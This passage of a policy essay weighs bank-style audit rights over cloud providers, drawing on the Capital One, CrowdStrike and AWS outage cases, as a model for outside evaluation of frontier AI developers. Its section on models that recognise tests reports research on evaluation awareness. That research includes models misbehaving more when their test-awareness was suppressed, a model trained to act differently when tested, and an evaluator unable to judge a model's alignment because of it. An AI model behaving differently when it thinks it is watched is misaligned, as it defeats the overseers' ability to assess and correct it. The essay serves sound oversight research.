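This is weaker evidence of a failed inspection than it appears, because the examiners had come to look at Amazon's backup systems, and the bank's supervisor later blamed the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, found in its *Consent Order* (2020) that Capital One had moved to the cloud in about 2015 without an effective risk assessment. It also found that the bank's network security was inadequate and that it handled alerts badly. The bank's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and when they raised concerns, the board failed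 to act effectively on some of them. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. The OCC (2020) fined it $80 million.

A thorough inspection of Amazon would probably have missed the problem, because the weaknesses the OCC described were in the bank's own part of the system. The bank's auditors didn't need anyone's permission to inspect that part, yet they still missed many of the weaknesses. An inspector at an AI developer could likewise find nothing wrong while a hospital gave the developer's model unrestricted access to patients' records.

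### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* describes minimal harm to consumers of British financial firms. Firms coped better if they had already identified the systems their important services depended on and rehearsed severe failures. Clear contracts also helped firms get information from affected suppliers.

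The FCA's lessons include testing updates before installing them and releasing them to a few users at a time, but nothing about audit rights. An auditor could have asked CrowdStrike how it tested and released its updates, and the answer might have worried them. But the British evidence supports preparing for a supplier's failure much more than inspecting the supplier.

### Amazon, 2025

The outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 is the most informative of the three, because the fault was the provider's and Amazon published a detailed explanation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that keeps the network address of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One program draws up plans for the address, and three copies of another program apply them. That night it went wrong in five steps:

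1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed copy, relying on its old check, replaced the newer plan with its own.
4. The second copy then deleted this plan because it was out of date.
5. DynamoDB was left without an address, so programs that needed the service couldn't connect to it.

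Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours because its loss had caused other Amazon systems to fail. One of these, which manages physical servers, had too large a backlog to make progress, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from that. The outage disrupted Lloyds Banking Group, among others, according to Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* (2025).

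The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group had audited Amazon in each of the three previous years, and its 2024 audit covered system changes and incident response. Its auditors may never have looked at this service. Even if they had, they would have been very unlikely to find a fault that Amazon's own engineers had missed and that appeared only when two programs ran in an unlucky order. But an auditor could have found the missing recovery procedure by asking what staff would do if the server system became overloaded. Similarly, an inspector at an AI developer is more likely to discover that nobody reads the monitoring alerts than to discover a backdoor.

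Neither the EU nor Britain had designated Amazon yet when the outage happened, so it didn't test direct oversight. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury hadn't designated the company, according to Computer Weekly (2025).

### Why the record can't settle whether audits prevent failures

Incident statistics don't help much yet. The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, but that was the first year of reporting under DORA, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The authorities don't cite the October outage when they explain the year's peaks.

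One of those events was a failure at TARGET, the system through which euro area banks settle payments. A very rare storage fault stopped its main payment service for about ten hours. The euro area's central banks run TARGET themselves, so they had complete access to inspect it without needing a contract or statute, but that access didn't prevent the failure.

Even with good statistics, it would take a long time to show that audits reduce outages. Suppose an unaudited provider has a serious outage every three years on average, and audits would prevent a third of them. The provider would then average 3.3 outages a decade without audits and 2.2 with them. But even without audits, it would have about a 35% chance of two or fewer outages in a decade, so a count that low at an audited provider would be weak evidence that the audits had worked.

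The best evidence would be the audit findings and what providers did about them, but these are mostly secret. If auditors had found a dangerous fault at Amazon in 2023 and Amazon had fixed it, the public would never have heard about it, whereas outages are widely known. Secrecy may therefore make audits look less useful than they are, and it prevents anyone outside the system from showing that they are useful. The banking record is much stronger evidence that outsiders can get access to powerful technology companies than that this access prevents failures.

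Supervisors could improve the evidence by publishing, without naming providers, how many serious faults examiners found in audits and how many the providers fixed on time. The three European authorities already publish incident data the same way. An authority for frontier models would find this harder, because there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one a figure referred to.

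### Harm to people who aren't customers

A bank loses money and customers when its cloud provider fails, so it wants an auditor to find the faults. Users of an AI model may not want this. Someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to complain, and an ordinary business may prefer a model that refuses less. The people who would be harmed have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it.

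When a bank failure stops payments, shops and employees suffer as well as the bank. Supervisors exist partly because banks' own interests don't make them careful enough. But a bank and its supervisor still want roughly the same thing from a cloud provider, so the bank is a useful inspector, though not a diligent one. A model's customers, however, may want the opposite of what an evaluator wants.

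The analogy with contractual audit rights fails for harms that customers don't mind, because evaluators can't rely on customers to demand access or act on the findings. Evaluators would therefore need stronger rights than the banks have. A public authority would have to hold those rights by statute, on behalf of people outside the contract.

### Models that recognise tests

A server doesn't work differently because an auditor is watching. A model might, if it can tell a test from real use.

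In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They used 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After showing a model a record, they asked it up to five questions, such as whether somebody would use the answer or only grade it. The record's score was the share of replies that pointed to a test. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

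The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, each company's newest scored highest. Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83 over three models. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but its lowest score came from Haiku, a smaller model, so size may explain part of the rise. All three companies have since released newer models, which may well score higher.

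Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked. Unless asked, a model may never consider whether it is being tested, or it may do so and behave the same anyway. The evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it mentioned being tested less often, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

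A model may recognise more about being tested than it writes down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones. An evaluator who finds no suspicion in a model's written reasoning could therefore be wrong to conclude that the test was fair.

The problem has already stopped one assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was the right decision, but it left the model's alignment undetermined even though the evaluator had access to the model.

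Surprise visits don't stop a model from recognising a test, so the analogy with banking fails here and evaluators need different rights. These include access to logs of real use, where there were fewer signs of a test, and permission to alter the model's internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. But they knew what they had trained into the model, which an evaluator wouldn't know about an unfamiliar model.

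Logs would also help evaluators make tests more realistic. In one method, evaluators take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that replacing even the last nine messages didn't remove the traces of the original model. They recommend starting from conversations with models in the same family as the one being tested. For a closed model, the developer holds most of those conversations.

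### Testing without settled standards

Model evaluators have much less guidance to work from than cloud auditors, who can use published catalogues of controls. Two competent cloud auditors will usually agree on whether a provider has a given control in place.

*EvalDetectBench* shows how much an evaluation's results can depend on its method. When Li and colleagues used a fixed set of questions instead of choosing questions for each model, they underestimated some models' ability by up to 0.08, which is more than the whole improvement across OpenAI's three models. Questions that worked well on one model could be nearly useless on another. The choice of real conversations also affected the results, because models tended to judge Claude's conversations more natural than those of other models. Two careful evaluators could therefore rank the same models differently.

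This is a strong objection to certifying models as safe, where the comparison with banking fails for now. It is a weaker objection to inspection, because an inspector can establish whether a weapons filter was running, whether staff answered an alarm or whether the company followed its own safety policy without an agreed test. Evaluators also have to try tests on frontier models to find out which ones work, so withholding access until standards exist would delay the standards.

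Evaluators need the right to choose their own methods, change them when one fails and explain them in public so that others can check the work. Bank auditors rarely have to insist on this right. A contract listing approved tests would be easier for the developer to plan around, but it would lock in methods that may be out of date within a year.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If an auditor loses a plan of a cloud provider's backup systems, the provider can change those systems, but an AI developer has no comparable remedy once somebody has copied its model's weights.

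Leaked bank data, like stolen model weights, can't be taken back. The Capital One breach exposed the details of 106 million people, and supervisors still send examiners to places that hold such data. So the permanence of a leak doesn't by itself justify keeping inspectors out. But losing weights is worse than losing most records, because stolen weights can be used to do new things, including things the developer never allowed.

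Evaluators should have narrower access rights than bank inspectors. Bank inspectors may copy documents, but evaluators should normally work on the developer's machines and not take a copy of the weights. The risk that weights could be stolen is no reason to limit access to incident reports or interviews with staff, because these wouldn't enable a thief to run the model.

### Audits that take longer than a model lasts

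A developer can release several models in two months. Li and colleagues cite system cards, which are developers' own reports on new models, for two Anthropic models from April 2026. The 2024 audit of Amazon took ten months. If a developer released a model every two months, about five would come out during an audit of that length, and the final report might describe a model that few people still used.

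Cloud companies change their software constantly too, and auditors check the provider's process for making changes rather than every version. They assume that a sound process will catch most bad changes. Evaluators could likewise examine once a year how a developer decides that a model is safe to release. They would learn, for instance, whether the safety team can delay a launch or whether anyone reruns the tests after last-minute training.

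Auditing the process works less well for models, because a sound process can still produce a model with an ability nobody expected. The CrowdStrike failure shows that a single update can do a lot of damage between audits. Its effects were obvious at once, but a new model's dangerous ability might not be.

Evaluators of frontier models therefore need standing access rather than just an annual audit, so that they can test each important model before release without negotiating access each time. They also need to be told about major changes after release. A yearly audit would still be useful for examining how the company is run, which changes more slowly. Evaluators need the same rights over models used only inside the company. Those models have no release date, so the developer would have to tell evaluators when staff start using one.

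### Whether AI policy can reproduce what worked

DNB's leverage over cloud providers through their customers demonstrably worked, but DNB used it before most banks had moved to the cloud, and that kind of leverage has since weakened. According to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), 82% of the critical functions that large euro area banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, and 95% of these would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house.

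No authority decides who may use an AI model, so nobody can copy DNB's method directly. A legislature could get a similar effect by making outside access a condition of releasing a model, or of training one above a certain size. This would put the pressure on the developer and cover models that no bank buys. The EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the closest existing equivalent, but it is untested.

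As with cloud providers, the threat of a ban is most believable before anyone depends on the model. Once hospitals and ministries rely on it, smaller penalties that an authority can use, such as daily fines or a block on the next model, would be more useful than the power to ban the current one.
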